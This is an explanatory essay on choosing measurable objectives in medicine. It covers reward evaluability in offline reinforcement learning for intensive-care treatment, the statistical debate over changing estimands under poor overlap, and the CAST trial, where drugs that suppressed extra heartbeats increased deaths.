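With a very loose consistency threshold (Δc of 17), about half of the candidate rewards passed. With a Δc of 3, only the true reward did. The evaluability test also narrowed the choice to the true reward when Δe was 0.1. At looser thresholds, however, rewards for moving left were easier to evaluate than rewards for moving down. Both moves lead away from the goal, but the expert had often stepped left by mistake and had rarely moved down, so the records gave tighter estimates for rewards that matched the expert's errors.

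Two other tasks were standard control problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock backwards before it can climb out of a valley. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing its end above a certain height. The researchers again trained an expert on the true objective of finishing quickly, and recorded 1,000 attempts with some random actions mixed in. The candidate rewards combined reaching the goal with two measures of position and speed. Most admissible rewards gave a positive weight to reaching the goal.

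The researchers then tightened the thresholds until only three rewards were left for each task. For Mountain Car, two of the three put most of their weight on the goal, while the third mainly rewarded position and penalised velocity. For Acrobot, one gave the goal no weight and depended almost entirely on the position of the first link. Prasad and colleagues suggest that such rewards may help a program learn faster, by encouraging the car to reverse or the pendulum to start moving. That is plausible, but a reward can therefore pass both tests while giving no weight to the task's goal.

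The last simulation concerned HIV treatment. At each step a program gave a patient either, both or neither of two drugs. The true reward depended on the amount of virus, the number of white blood cells attacking it, and the use of drugs, which have side effects. The admissible rewards clustered around a positive weight on white blood cells, as in the true reward. But the last three differed on whether drug use counted for or against a policy.

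The researchers also used this task to test whether their search could correct a poor first guess. Ignoring sign, the true weights were 0.1 for the virus, 0.5 for white blood cells and 0.4 for drugs. Starting from equal weights, the search produced 0.11, 0.57 and 0.32, much closer to the true values. Starting from white blood cells alone, it produced 0.14, 0.83 and 0.04. This added the missing penalties, but the one for drugs was only a tenth of its true size. Because the search looks for the admissible reward nearest the designer's guess, its result can keep most of the guess's errors.

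These results are weak evidence that evaluable rewards tend to be faithful. The admissible rewards were mostly close to the true reward, but the records came from experts trained on that reward. A policy that maximises the true reward will resemble what those experts did, so the records will cover it well and its value will be close to theirs. Both tests measure closeness to past behaviour, which in these experiments already reflected the true reward.

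A more demanding experiment would train the expert on a flawed reward and check whether the tests still favoured the true one. The leftward steps on the map suggest that the tests would probably favour the flawed one. In a hospital, the method's value therefore depends on the doctors. If they pursue the right goal with reasonable skill, closeness to their practice is evidence that a reward is faithful. If they share a bad habit, the method will tend to treat the habit as part of the goal.

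### The ventilator

Prasad and colleagues had a particular habit in mind when they turned to real patients. They report that doctors tend to be too cautious about weaning, which lengthens stays in intensive care and raises costs. The researchers used records of 6,883 admissions, training on 3,000 and testing on the other 3,883. To see how well the records could evaluate each policy, they calculated its effective sample size:

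effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Four records with equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. If one record has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 169 ÷ 103, or about 1.6, because the estimate depends mostly on that record. The researchers calculated the effective sample size for several starting rewards, and again after the search had moved each one into the admissible set, using stretches of about 20 time steps.

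| Starting reward | Effective sample size at the start | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise long ventilation only | 8 | 14 |
| Penalise reintubation only | 304 | 352 |
| Penalise abnormal vital signs only | 32 | 37 |
| Penalise all three equally | 16 | 33 |

A designer who chose among the three single penalties by evaluability alone would penalise reintubation. That penalty's effective sample size is 38 times that of penalising long ventilation, so if outcomes were similar, the margin of error would be about six times smaller. Preventing patients from having to go back on the ventilator is a sensible aim, but a program can achieve it perfectly by never taking anyone off. Choosing by evaluability would have led the designer away from the problem the researchers wanted to solve, which was that patients stay on the ventilator too long.

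The admissible rewards as a whole also clustered around weights that favoured keeping patients on the ventilator for longer, as past doctors had done. Prasad and colleagues present this clustering as useful because it can reveal a bias in expert behaviour that a designer might want to correct. They started from a penalty on long ventilation and searched for the nearest admissible reward, and they do not recommend simply adopting one from the middle of the cluster. The reward they found put a weight of 0.72 on long ventilation and 0.14 on each of the other penalties, so it preserved most of the designer's intention.

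But the effective sample size for that reward was only 14, so passing both tests had not made the policy easy to evaluate. The search made far less difference than the choice of starting reward. The designer could keep the original aim and judge the policy on the equivalent of 14 records, or have the equivalent of more than 300 for an aim under which the old habit is acceptable. In the gain formula, a larger effective sample size raises r but provides no information about ρ. Statisticians with the same shortage of comparable records often keep the outcome and change which patients they ask about, for example with overlap weights.

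The records also contained no cases in which a decision about weaning had ended in death, the most serious outcome, because all 6,883 admissions were of patients whom the hospital had successfully discharged. Death therefore could not be part of the reward. The omission came from how the researchers selected patients, not from the test of evaluability. But the test could not have detected it, because an estimate can be precise for the patients in the records without covering anyone else.

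### Survival or physiology

Xu and colleagues deliberately leave death out of the reward in their medR system because they consider survival too noisy to learn from. They would train the program on physiology and use deaths to judge a reward. Even when they use deaths for comparison, they count only those in intensive care. They argue that a program penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake.

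To build a reward, their system first gives a language model statistics about each measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model selects the most important measurements several times, the system keeps those chosen in most rounds, and clinicians check the list. For sepsis, the list was an organ-failure score, lactate, urine output, mean blood pressure, heart rate and base excess (a measure of acidity in the blood).

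The language model then writes a program that scores the patient's health. The score is higher when measurements are closer to normal, with less credit for measurements that are several hours old. The reward is the change in this score from one step to the next, minus a penalty for higher doses. Rewarding change is meant to ensure that keeping a patient stable without any recovery earns no points. The language model's instructions were to avoid measurements closely tied to treatment, but blood pressure, which vasopressors raise directly, stayed on the list.

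The language model writes 20 such rewards, and Xu and colleagues use three correlations to choose among them. The most relevant is between a patient's total reward and a combination of survival and stable organ function. It compares patients, whereas the correlations that companies estimate from past experiments compare the effects of treatments. Patients with a milder illness may improve on the measurements and survive whatever treatment they receive, so a high correlation doesn't show that treatments which improve the measurements also save lives.

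They tested the system on three groups: 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. The scores below are estimates from old records, and higher is better.

| What the program was trained on | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Conventional physiological reward | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
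| Survival plus physiology | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR's reward (written by GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Rewarding survival alone produced the worst trained program for ventilation, as it did for sepsis. This was not the case for dialysis, but the intervals there are too wide to rank the programs with much confidence.

DeepSeek-R1, the language model that wrote the scoring reward, had no part in training the programs, which is fairer than scoring each program with its own reward. But if DeepSeek-R1's reward gave credit for the same sort of physiological improvement as medR's, it would favour programs trained on physiology. Doctors also scored lowest in all three groups, usually by a wide margin, which is another reason for caution. It seems more likely that the score measures something doctors were not trying to maximise than that every program, including the ones the researchers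 consider badly trained, would treat patients much better than doctors do.

They also cite as evidence how often each program agreed with the doctors of patients who survived. For sepsis, the program trained on survival agreed 25.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for conventional physiology and 27.7% for medR. The gap is small, and if robust patients often survive poor treatment, as they argue, then agreement with survivors' doctors is weak evidence that a program recommends good treatment.

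*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards using a method that does take deaths into account. The two teams share a researcher, Mengling Feng. Tan's team argue that the usual off-policy scores cannot properly compare policies trained on different rewards, because each score presupposes a reward. They instead examined whether patients did worse the further their doctors departed from a policy's recommendations, after adjusting for age, illness on arrival and other factors.

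Their own reward came from the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. A language model read each summary and graded the patient's course from 1 (a rapid and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). A second program then learned a reward that gave higher scores to patients with higher grades. On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. This is an attempt to evaluate a broad goal without reducing it to a few vital signs.

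The choice of reward made almost no difference to how strongly the policy was linked to deaths. For each standard deviation by which doctors departed from the policy, the odds of death were about 1.6 times higher, whether the policy came from the summaries, from survival alone, or from a mixture of survival, organ failure and lactate. The policy based on summaries did better on recovery, with the strongest link to days free of organ support. These results show no sign that survival is too noisy a reward to produce a policy linked to survival, and some sign that survival alone misses other things patients care about.

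These links don't establish that following any of the policies would help patients. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a policy that recommends low doses will disagree most with the treatment of the patients most likely to die. Adjusting for how sick patients were on arrival removes only part of this bias. Tan and colleagues also report that doctors who departed further from the study's policy gave more fluid and vasopressor, but that is nearly true by definition for a policy that recommends low doses.

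A study of pain relief supports keeping a penalty for death in the reward. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used records of 47,144 intensive care stays to train two programs that set hourly doses of opioids and sedatives. One was rewarded only for reducing reported pain. The other was also penalised if the patient died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, and this penalty had ten times the weight of the penalty for pain. The researchers worried that a program rewarded only for reducing pain would favour doses that made patients comfortable in intensive care but more likely to die afterwards.

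The more closely doctors' doses matched the pain-only program, the more often patients died (a correlation of 0.119). Patients died less often when doses more closely matched the program that also counted deaths (−0.316). The programs differed most for patients with several other illnesses, for whom the pain-only program recommended more opioids and less of the sedative propofol than the other program did. The researchers note that giving fragile patients less opioid is consistent with clinical guidelines.

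This is what one would expect if a quick, easily measured proxy had displaced the real goal, but the evidence has a serious weakness. The pain-only program recommended doses typical of sicker patients, so the patients whose treatment matched it may have died more often because they were sicker. Matching the program that counted deaths was also more strongly linked to low pain than matching the pain-only program was. Training on pain alone should not normally make a program worse at reducing pain, which suggests that the correlations partly reflect differences between the patients. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and say that they do not show causation.

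The case for replacing survival with physiology is therefore weaker than the medR scores make it look, and the case against it rests on associations. Combining the two is a reasonable compromise, though someone has to choose the weights. In the DeepEN study of tube feeding, adding physiology with a small weight gave a better estimated result than using survival alone.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends that researchers vary those reward weights in their main analysis rather than in an appendix. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, Zhao writes, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner." This matters for results like those of the vasopressin study, whose apparent benefit depended on the weights. Zhao also advises researchers to report the effective sample size and to avoid expressing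 absolute clinical rules as large penalties, which enough reward elsewhere can outweigh.

Zhao wants researchers who use a surrogate outcome to explain what evidence links it to benefit for patients. A hospital could not get all of that evidence from the ventilator records, however large their effective sample size. The records might show which patients came off the ventilator sooner, but not whether coming off sooner affected survival, because they include only patients who survived.

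## The statisticians' dispute: changing the question to one the data can answer

Statisticians who have too few comparable records sometimes change whose outcomes they study. This changes the *estimand*, the quantity a study is meant to estimate, including the group it is estimated for. *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) shows how to choose the estimand that the available data can measure most precisely.

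The usual estimand is the *average treatment effect*. This is the difference between people's outcomes with a treatment and without it, averaged over a whole population. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers compare treated and untreated people who are otherwise similar, and they assume that they have recorded everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. The comparison also needs overlap. The *propensity score*, written e, is the probability that someone with given characteristics receives the treatment. In a group of n similar people, with σ as the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

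standard error = σ ÷ √(n × e × (1 − e))

The product e × (1 − e) is largest when half the group receives the treatment. It shrinks towards zero when almost everyone or almost nobody receives it, because one side of the comparison is then nearly empty.

### A precise answer with the opposite sign

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, in two groups of 500, and measures their quality of life on a scale with a standard deviation of 5 points. In group A, doctors gave half the patients a treatment, and the treatment raises scores by 2 points. In group B, they gave it to only ten patients (2%), and it lowers scores by 3 points. The average effect across all patients is −0.5 points. The standard error of the estimated effect is 0.45 for group A, 1.6 for group B and 0.83 for all patients.

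One remedy is *trimming*, which means dropping people whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. This shrinks the sample, but it can make the estimate more precise if the people dropped added mostly noise. With two groups of equal size, dropping one reduces the standard error whenever its estimate has more than three times the variance of the other's. Here the ratio is nearly 13. Crump and colleagues derived the best cutoff for the general case and found that simply keeping people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 does almost as well. Across the distributions they tried, this rule's variance was at most 4% higher. In the example, the rule removes group B.

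*Overlap weights* are a smoother version, in which each person counts in proportion to e × (1 − e). This is 0.25 in group A and 0.0196 in group B. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, no other weighting gives a more precise estimate. The table also includes a more familiar estimand, the effect on the patients who received the treatment. The last column shows how far each estimate would typically be from the effect on everyone, counting both random error and the difference between the two estimands.

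| Whose effect | Weight on group A | True effect | Standard error | Typical error about everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Patients who received the treatment | 96% | +1.81 | 0.43 | 2.35 |
| Overlap-weighted patients | 93% | +1.64 | 0.43 | 2.18 |
| Group A only (trimming) | 100% | +2 | 0.45 | 2.54 |

Every figure in the third column is correct for the people it describes. But a hospital deciding whether to treat everyone needs the figure in the first row, and based on that figure it should not. The direct estimate is too noisy to establish this and would come out positive 27% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for the overlap-weighted estimate. With about 10,600 patients, an estimate of −0.5 for everyone would become statistically significant, but the overlap-weighted effect would remain +1.64 however much data was added.

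Crump and colleagues propose that researchers report the precise estimate alongside the imprecise one. That would work well in this example, because anyone who sees −0.5 for all patients and +2 for half of them can work out that the effect on the other half is about −3. Crump and colleagues also suggest that their approach suits researchers who want to know whether a treatment harms or benefits at least some group. Here the approach would detect the benefit but miss the harm, because doctors rarely treat the patients whom the treatment harms.

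They tested the method on records of a job-training programme in the United States, comparing 185 trainees with 2,490 people from a general household survey. The two groups had little in common. In the year before the programme, the trainees had earned about $1,500 on average and the others about $19,000. The estimated effect across all 2,675 people was a loss of $14,750, but the standard error was $637,900, far too large for the estimate to be informative. The best cutoff kept only 312 of them and reduced the standard error to $1,690.

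The estimates depended heavily on the cutoff. Keeping people with scores between 0.01 and 0.99 gave a gain of $4,970, more than twice its standard error. Keeping those between 0.1 and 0.9 gave a loss of $740, well within the margin of error. Crump and colleagues expected the estimates to vary because each cutoff defines a different population, and they warn against strong conclusions. But a researcher with a preferred answer could choose the cutoff that produces it. Their rule protects against this by using only people's characteristics and treatment, so a researcher can settle on the population before looking at any outcomes.

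### The quarrel over credible answers

Economists argued over a similar substitution a few years later. During the Vietnam War, a lottery assigned young American men random numbers that determined who was most likely to be drafted. Economists could therefore estimate how military service affected earnings by comparing the later earnings of men with different numbers. But this comparison gives the effect only for men who served because of their number, not for volunteers or for men who would have avoided service whatever number they drew. Economists call this narrower effect a *local average treatment effect*, or LATE.

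Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, criticised economists' growing reliance on such methods and on randomised trials. In an earlier version of the paper, Deaton said this was worse than the old story of someone who searches where the light is good, because these economists controlled the light, let it fall anywhere, and then announced that whatever it showed was what they had been looking for. Around the same time, James Heckman and Sergio Urzua complained that a LATE is often hard to interpret as the answer to any interesting economic question.

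Guido Imbens (2009), who helped invent the LATE and co-wrote *Moving the Goalposts*, replied to all three in *Better LATE Than Nothing*. He argued that a credible estimate for part of a population is better than an estimate for all of it that nobody has reason to believe. He gave the example of California officials deciding whether to reduce class sizes. They might have a randomised experiment from Tennessee, a study of Israeli schools and a study of natural variation in Connecticut. They could not learn from any of these what would happen in California, but positive results in all three should make them more optimistic. They could give more weight to the more credible studies and to those of schools more like their own.

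This is a good argument for using indirect evidence, but it works best when the studies cover different people. If several hospitals had records like those in the example and each chose the most precise estimand, all of them would report on patients like those in group A. Their agreement would look reassuring, even though none of them had reported on patients like those in group B.

Imbens's main concern about his own side's movement towards credible estimates was that it might lead researchers to avoid questions they could not settle by experiment, such as the effects of mergers or macroeconomic policy. He pointed out that scientists came to accept, without any direct experimental evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer. This is the worry about evaluable objectives applied to a whole research programme, in which every study may be sound but the important questions go unstudied.

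Drug regulators have mostly sided with Deaton about which step comes first. ICH E9(R1), a guideline on clinical trials adopted in 2019, asks companies to define the estimand from the clinical question before choosing a method of analysis. If a company cannot design a trial that would estimate it reliably, the guideline says the company should consider a different estimand. The hospital in the example would therefore have to decide at the start whether it wanted to know about everyone or only about patients for whom its doctors were undecided. It could still end up studying group A, but it would have to do so openly.

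### Why some patients are missing

Studying group A could be the right choice, depending on why doctors rarely treat group B. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, distinguish accidental gaps in the data, which a larger sample would fill, from gaps that exist because doctors have a clear reason to treat certain patients one way. They argue that in the second case, the effect on everyone is the wrong thing to estimate. For example, a study of breastfeeding has no reason to include infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed. On this view, overlap weights pick out the patients whose treatment doctors are uncertain about, and these are the patients a study can help.

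That defence fits the example as it stands. Doctors avoid the treatment in group B, where it does harm, and the only open question is whether to use it more in group A. The answer of about +2 is what they need, provided they apply it only to patients like those in group A.

But doctors may also leave patients untreated out of habit or because of cost. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection*, point out that treatments are not always assigned fairly across demographic groups, so an even split between treated and untreated patients may not reflect medical uncertainty. Suppose group B consists of poorer patients who were seldom offered an expensive drug that would raise their scores by 3 points. The average effect on everyone is +2.5, but the overlap-weighted effect is +2.07. Overlap weighting understates the benefit because it gives very little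 weight to the patients who would gain most. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) similarly object that, in research meant to inform policy, the people who remain after trimming may not represent the population that policymakers care about.

So the error from changing the estimand can have a predictable direction, but predicting it requires knowing how people came to be treated. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients it would harm, dropping those patients makes the treatment look better than it is for the whole population. If they withhold it from patients it would help, dropping them makes it look worse. Trimming also removes patients whom doctors almost always treat, and if these patients benefit most, dropping them lowers the estimate.

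### Keeping the question

The economist Charles Manski proposed instead keeping the original question and reporting a range. Suppose scores in the example run from 0 to 40 and untreated patients in both groups average 20. Nobody knows how treated patients would have done without treatment, or untreated patients with it, but those scores must lie between 0 and 40. Filling in the least and most favourable values gives an average effect between −19.5 and +20.5. Susmann, McClean and Díaz explain in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) that bounds of this kind always include zero, so they can never establish whether a treatment helps.

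Manski's bounds are so wide because he did not assume that researchers had measured every confounder. Susmann and colleagues do make that assumption, and use the worst and best cases only where overlap fails. In the example, the hospital has plenty of untreated patients in group B, so only the results of treating that group are in doubt. If the average treated score in group B could be anything from 0 to 40, the effect on everyone lies between −9 and +11. This range contains the true value of −0.5 but does not help in deciding whether to treat everyone.

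The method becomes useful when few patients lack overlap, because each missing average widens the range in proportion to the share of patients affected. If group B made up 4% of the patients instead of half, the same calculation would give a range of +1.1 to +2.7. The hospital could then conclude that treating everyone would raise the average score, even without knowing the effect in group B. These ranges leave out random error, which would widen them somewhat. They also require a known minimum and maximum for the outcome, which are easy to set for survival but harder for income.

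Worst cases are often too pessimistic, since similar patients tend to respond in similar ways. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) limits how sharply outcomes can change as patients' characteristics change. It relaxes the limit until the study's conclusion no longer holds, and compares the limit at that point with how sharply outcomes change where overlap is good. In the two-group example, the results from group A suggest that the treatment helps. For the average effect on everyone to be zero, the effect in group B would have to be −2, four points lower than in group A. Doctors could discuss whether such a difference is plausible, which is more useful than being told only that the answer is uncertain.

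Their simulations also show the danger of selecting for precision. When they chose the cutoff that gave the shortest confidence interval, the interval moved further from the true average effect as overlap got worse. Such a short interval looks like strong evidence, and a reader interested in the whole population would have no warning that it was misplaced.

Better estimation can sometimes make it unnecessary to change the question. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that drops the records with extreme weights, then uses a curve fitted to the remaining records to estimate what the dropped ones would have contributed. In simulations where the outcome model was wrong, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 34% of the time with ordinary trimming at 0.10, compared with about 95% of the time with the correction.

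They also found a case where keeping the original question and using a standard estimator gave a badly wrong answer. In a study of American workplace retirement plans, the standard estimate implied that taking part in a plan reduced people's financial assets by $13,042. Two people with enormous weights caused this result. The corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864, in line with earlier research. This supports Crump's worry about noisy estimates, but not the conclusion that researchers must change the estimand. The correction depends on extrapolating from similar records, so it would be of little use in the two-group example, where there are no patients between those treated half the time and those treated 2% of the time.

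### What a different question costs

Researchers who change the estimand can at least try to measure how far the new one is from the original. Barnard and colleagues divide the systematic error in an estimate into ordinary statistical bias and *estimand mismatch*, the difference between the effect a method estimates and the effect the researcher originally wanted. In the example, using overlap weights produces a mismatch of 2.14 points, the distance from −0.5 to +1.64.

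They also show that the choice need not be all or nothing. Their weights take the form:

weight = eᶜ × (1 − e)ᵈ

Setting c and d to 0 counts everyone equally, setting both to 1 gives overlap weights, and values in between give a compromise. In the example, setting both to 0.5 puts 78% of the weight on group A and gives an effect of +0.91, with a standard error of 0.49. This achieves most of the precision gain of overlap weights with two-thirds of the mismatch, but the effect still has the wrong sign for the population.

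Overlap weights would give a more accurate answer about everyone than the direct estimate if the effects in the two groups differed by less than about 1.7 points. Here they differ by 5. The hospital cannot easily discover this, because the shortage of records that prompted the change of question also makes the difference hard to estimate. With only ten treated patients in group B, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1.7 points. Crump and colleagues considered choosing the estimand by total error, including the mismatch between the new question and the original one, and rejected the idea for this reason.

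Barnard and colleagues therefore measure how much the reweighted patients differ from the original population in their recorded characteristics. Chen, Chen and Yu (2021), in *A Generalizability Score for Aggregate Causal Effect*, do something similar for applying a study's results to a new population. Their score identifies, for any share of that population, the people for whom the estimate would be most precise. A researcher can then see how much precision is lost as the share grows, and may find that the estimate is precise for 90% of people but too imprecise to use once the last 10% are included. Both methods show the trade-off between gaining precision and keeping the original population, but two groups with similar characteristics can still have very different effects.

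Researchers who know which characteristics alter a treatment's effect can change the question less. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025), in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, make treated and untreated patients comparable on every characteristic, but require only some characteristics to match the original population. If older patients rarely receive a drug that works equally well at every age, the average age in the study can differ from the original population's and the estimate will still apply to everyone. The method would not help in the two-group example, because the characteristic that determines treatment also determines whether the treatment helps or harms.

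A changed estimand can also shift unintentionally. *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (Okubo, 2026) proves that two equally valid ways of adjusting for differences between patients can make overlap weighting estimate different effects. Suppose half the patients in group A happen to see a doctor who treats 90% of them, and the other half see one who treats 10%. The choice of doctor affects the outcome only through treatment, so a researcher may adjust for it or leave it out. Adjusting for it lowers the overlap weight in group A from 0.25 to 0.09, and the overlap-weighted effect falls from +1.64 to +1.11. The average effect on everyone is −0.5 in both analyses. Two teams could therefore analyse the same records correctly, publish different overlap-weighted results, and believe that they disagreed about the treatment.

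### From an estimate to an objective

A designer who chooses a reward because they can evaluate it from the records makes a similar trade, but judges precision by the effective sample size instead of the standard error. In both fields the loss is hard to measure because it depends on cases that are nearly absent from the records.

The statisticians' substitution is milder in one respect, because it changes whose outcomes count but not which outcome is measured. Suppose a program can decide separately for each group, and its objective is the overlap-weighted quality of life. With accurate estimates, it will treat group A and not group B, which is also the best policy for the whole population. Any weighting that gives both groups some weight leads to the same decision. Replacing quality of life with blood pressure can change the decision, since a drug can improve a patient's blood pressure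 and make that patient feel worse.

The protection fails when the program has to use one rule for everyone. It would then treat all 1,000 patients because the overlap-weighted effect is positive, lowering their scores by half a point on average. Trimming creates a different problem because it excludes group B entirely, so the objective doesn't penalise a treatment that harms half the patients.

Optimisation also rules out the remedy that Crump and colleagues recommended, which was to publish two estimates and let readers judge which one applies to them. A program needs a single ranking of policies, so someone has to choose one objective or fix the weights between several before training begins. Statisticians can guard against choosing a convenient answer by selecting a population without looking at outcomes. That safeguard is harder to apply here, because the test for admissible rewards depends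 on each policy's estimated results.

An estimate also stays the same after publication, and careful readers can apply it only to the people it describes. But when a program optimises an objective, it exposes that objective to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a measure that usually tracks a goal can stop tracking it at extreme values. Evidence that the objective started out close to the intended goal is therefore less reassuring.

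None of these methods can supply the comparison missing from group B. A randomised trial could, if doctors had enough doubt about the treatment to make one ethical. A trial of 200 patients from that group, half of them treated, would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, small enough to detect a loss of 3.

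## Randomised trials that tested a measurable target against patients' survival

A randomised trial can supply the comparison that old records lack, because chance rather than the doctor's judgement decides who gets the treatment. Such trials have tested some of the measurements that doctors used as targets for years, including extra heartbeats after a heart attack and average blood sugar in diabetes. These measurements responded quickly to treatment, and doctors had good reason to think that improving them would save lives. Both turned out to be misleading guides to survival, though in different ways.

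### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack are at higher risk of dying suddenly in the following months, often because the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, start to beat too fast or too chaotically to move blood. Many survivors also have extra beats, in which a ventricle contracts too early. These often cause few or no symptoms, but a portable recorder can count them, so a doctor can see within days whether a drug has reduced them. Finding out whether the drug prevents deaths takes hundreds of patients and many months.

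Extra beats also predicted death well. Mukharji, Rude and colleagues (1984), in *Risk factors for sudden death after acute myocardial infarction*, followed 533 survivors for up to two years. Of those who had both a weak heart and at least ten extra beats an hour, 18% died suddenly, 11 times the rate among patients with neither. Extra beats predicted death even after researchers allowed for how well the heart pumped, which suggests they were more than a sign of badly damaged muscle. Bigger, in *Do ventricular arrhythmias and left ventricular dysfunction predict mortality*, found that among 766 patients, those with three or more extra beats an hour had twice the risk of dying after such adjustments.

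Extra beats could also plausibly cause death, since a badly timed one can set off a fatal rhythm. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s. Doctors then spent two decades treating extra beats without evidence that this helped, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* (Suba, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2021).

In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study that compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. Three of the drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed extra heartbeats better than the placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that more than 70% of the patients who began follow-up on one of these three drugs stayed on it to the end. Patients on encainide and flecainide reported fewer adverse effects than patients on placebo.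 The researchers dropped the fourth drug, imipramine, and chose the other three for further testing.

The pilot study was too small to show whether any drug affected mortality, according to Veeva's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. If the 500 patients had been split into five equal groups, the later trial's death rates would have meant about five deaths in a year among 100 patients on placebo and about ten among 100 on a drug. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The researchers therefore chose the drugs by their effect on extra beats, which they could measure very precisely, although they could barely measure the effect on deaths.

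Individual doctors also could not have noticed the harm in their own patients. In the pilot's placebo group, 19% of patients had a serious event within a year, such as death or heart failure, that a doctor could have blamed on a drug if the patient had been taking one. When so many patients get worse without a drug, nobody can tell from single cases which deaths a drug has caused.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

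The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was large enough to compare death rates. It enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of the three drugs. Patients entered the main comparison only if a drug reduced their extra beats by at least 80% or their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had qualified, and the investigators randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

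The comparison included only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed extra heartbeats, so if suppressing them saved lives, these patients should have benefited.

The investigators had to stop giving encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5) and caused about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. They were meant to prevent deaths from abnormal rhythms and cardiac arrests, but these deaths and the cardiac arrests that patients survived were together 3.6 times as common on the drugs (1.7 to 8.5).

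The final count covered 1,498 patients, 755 on encainide or flecainide and 743 on placebo. The results were slightly less extreme, with 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo. Abnormal rhythms accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Survival after one year was 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

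Doctors already had beta-blockers, which reduced deaths after a heart attack. In a large American trial that ended in 1981, 7.2% of patients on the beta-blocker propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. Beta-blockers slow the heart, but they suppress extra beats much less thoroughly than flecainide does. A designer who ranked treatments by how well they suppressed extra beats would have put flecainide above propranolol, and a program rewarded for suppressing them would have learned to prescribe flecainide.

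### How a drug can suppress extra beats and still kill

An extra beat is usually harmless unless the heart muscle allows it to start something worse. One way this happens is *re-entry*, in which an electrical wave travels round a patch of scarred or oxygen-starved muscle and, on returning to where it began, finds muscle ready to contract again. The wave then keeps circling and drives the heart far too fast. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, explain that the wave can do this only if its length is shorter than the circuit, where:

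length of the wave = speed of the wave × time the muscle needs to recover

Suppose, with invented figures, that the circuit round a scar is 10 centimetres long. A wave that travels at 50 centimetres a second, through muscle that recovers in 0.25 seconds, is 12.5 centimetres long. This is longer than the circuit, so the wave runs into muscle that has not recovered and dies out. Flecainide slows the wave a great deal and also lengthens the recovery time. If the speed falls to 30 centimetres a second and the recovery time rises to 0.3 seconds, the wave is 9 centimetres long and can keep circling. A drug could therefore remove nine out of ten extra beats and still leave the patient in more danger, because each remaining beat is more likely to start a wave that keeps circling.

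Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, looked for evidence that a shortage of blood to the heart muscle made the drugs lethal. They counted each patient's first event, which could be a cardiac death or arrest, a new non-fatal heart attack, or new or worse angina (chest pain from poor blood supply). The two groups had almost the same number of events, but 55 of the 131 on the drugs (42%) were cardiac deaths or arrests, compared with 17 of the 129 on placebo (13%). The drugs seem to have made episodes fatal that patients would otherwise have survived.

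This explanation fits the deaths well, but it also implies that patients on the drugs should have had fewer nonfatal heart attacks and less angina. In the trial as a whole, both were about equally common in the two groups. Patients on the drugs also died more often from heart causes other than abnormal rhythms (17 deaths compared with 5), mostly from shock after a new heart attack. Flecainide weakens the heart's contractions, which may have contributed to these deaths. The drugs probably caused harm in more than one way, and counting extra beats would not have detected any of them.

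CAST did not show that extra heartbeats are harmless. It tested existing drugs, which had other effects besides removing those beats. If the beats sometimes trigger fatal rhythms, a drug that only removed them might still save lives.

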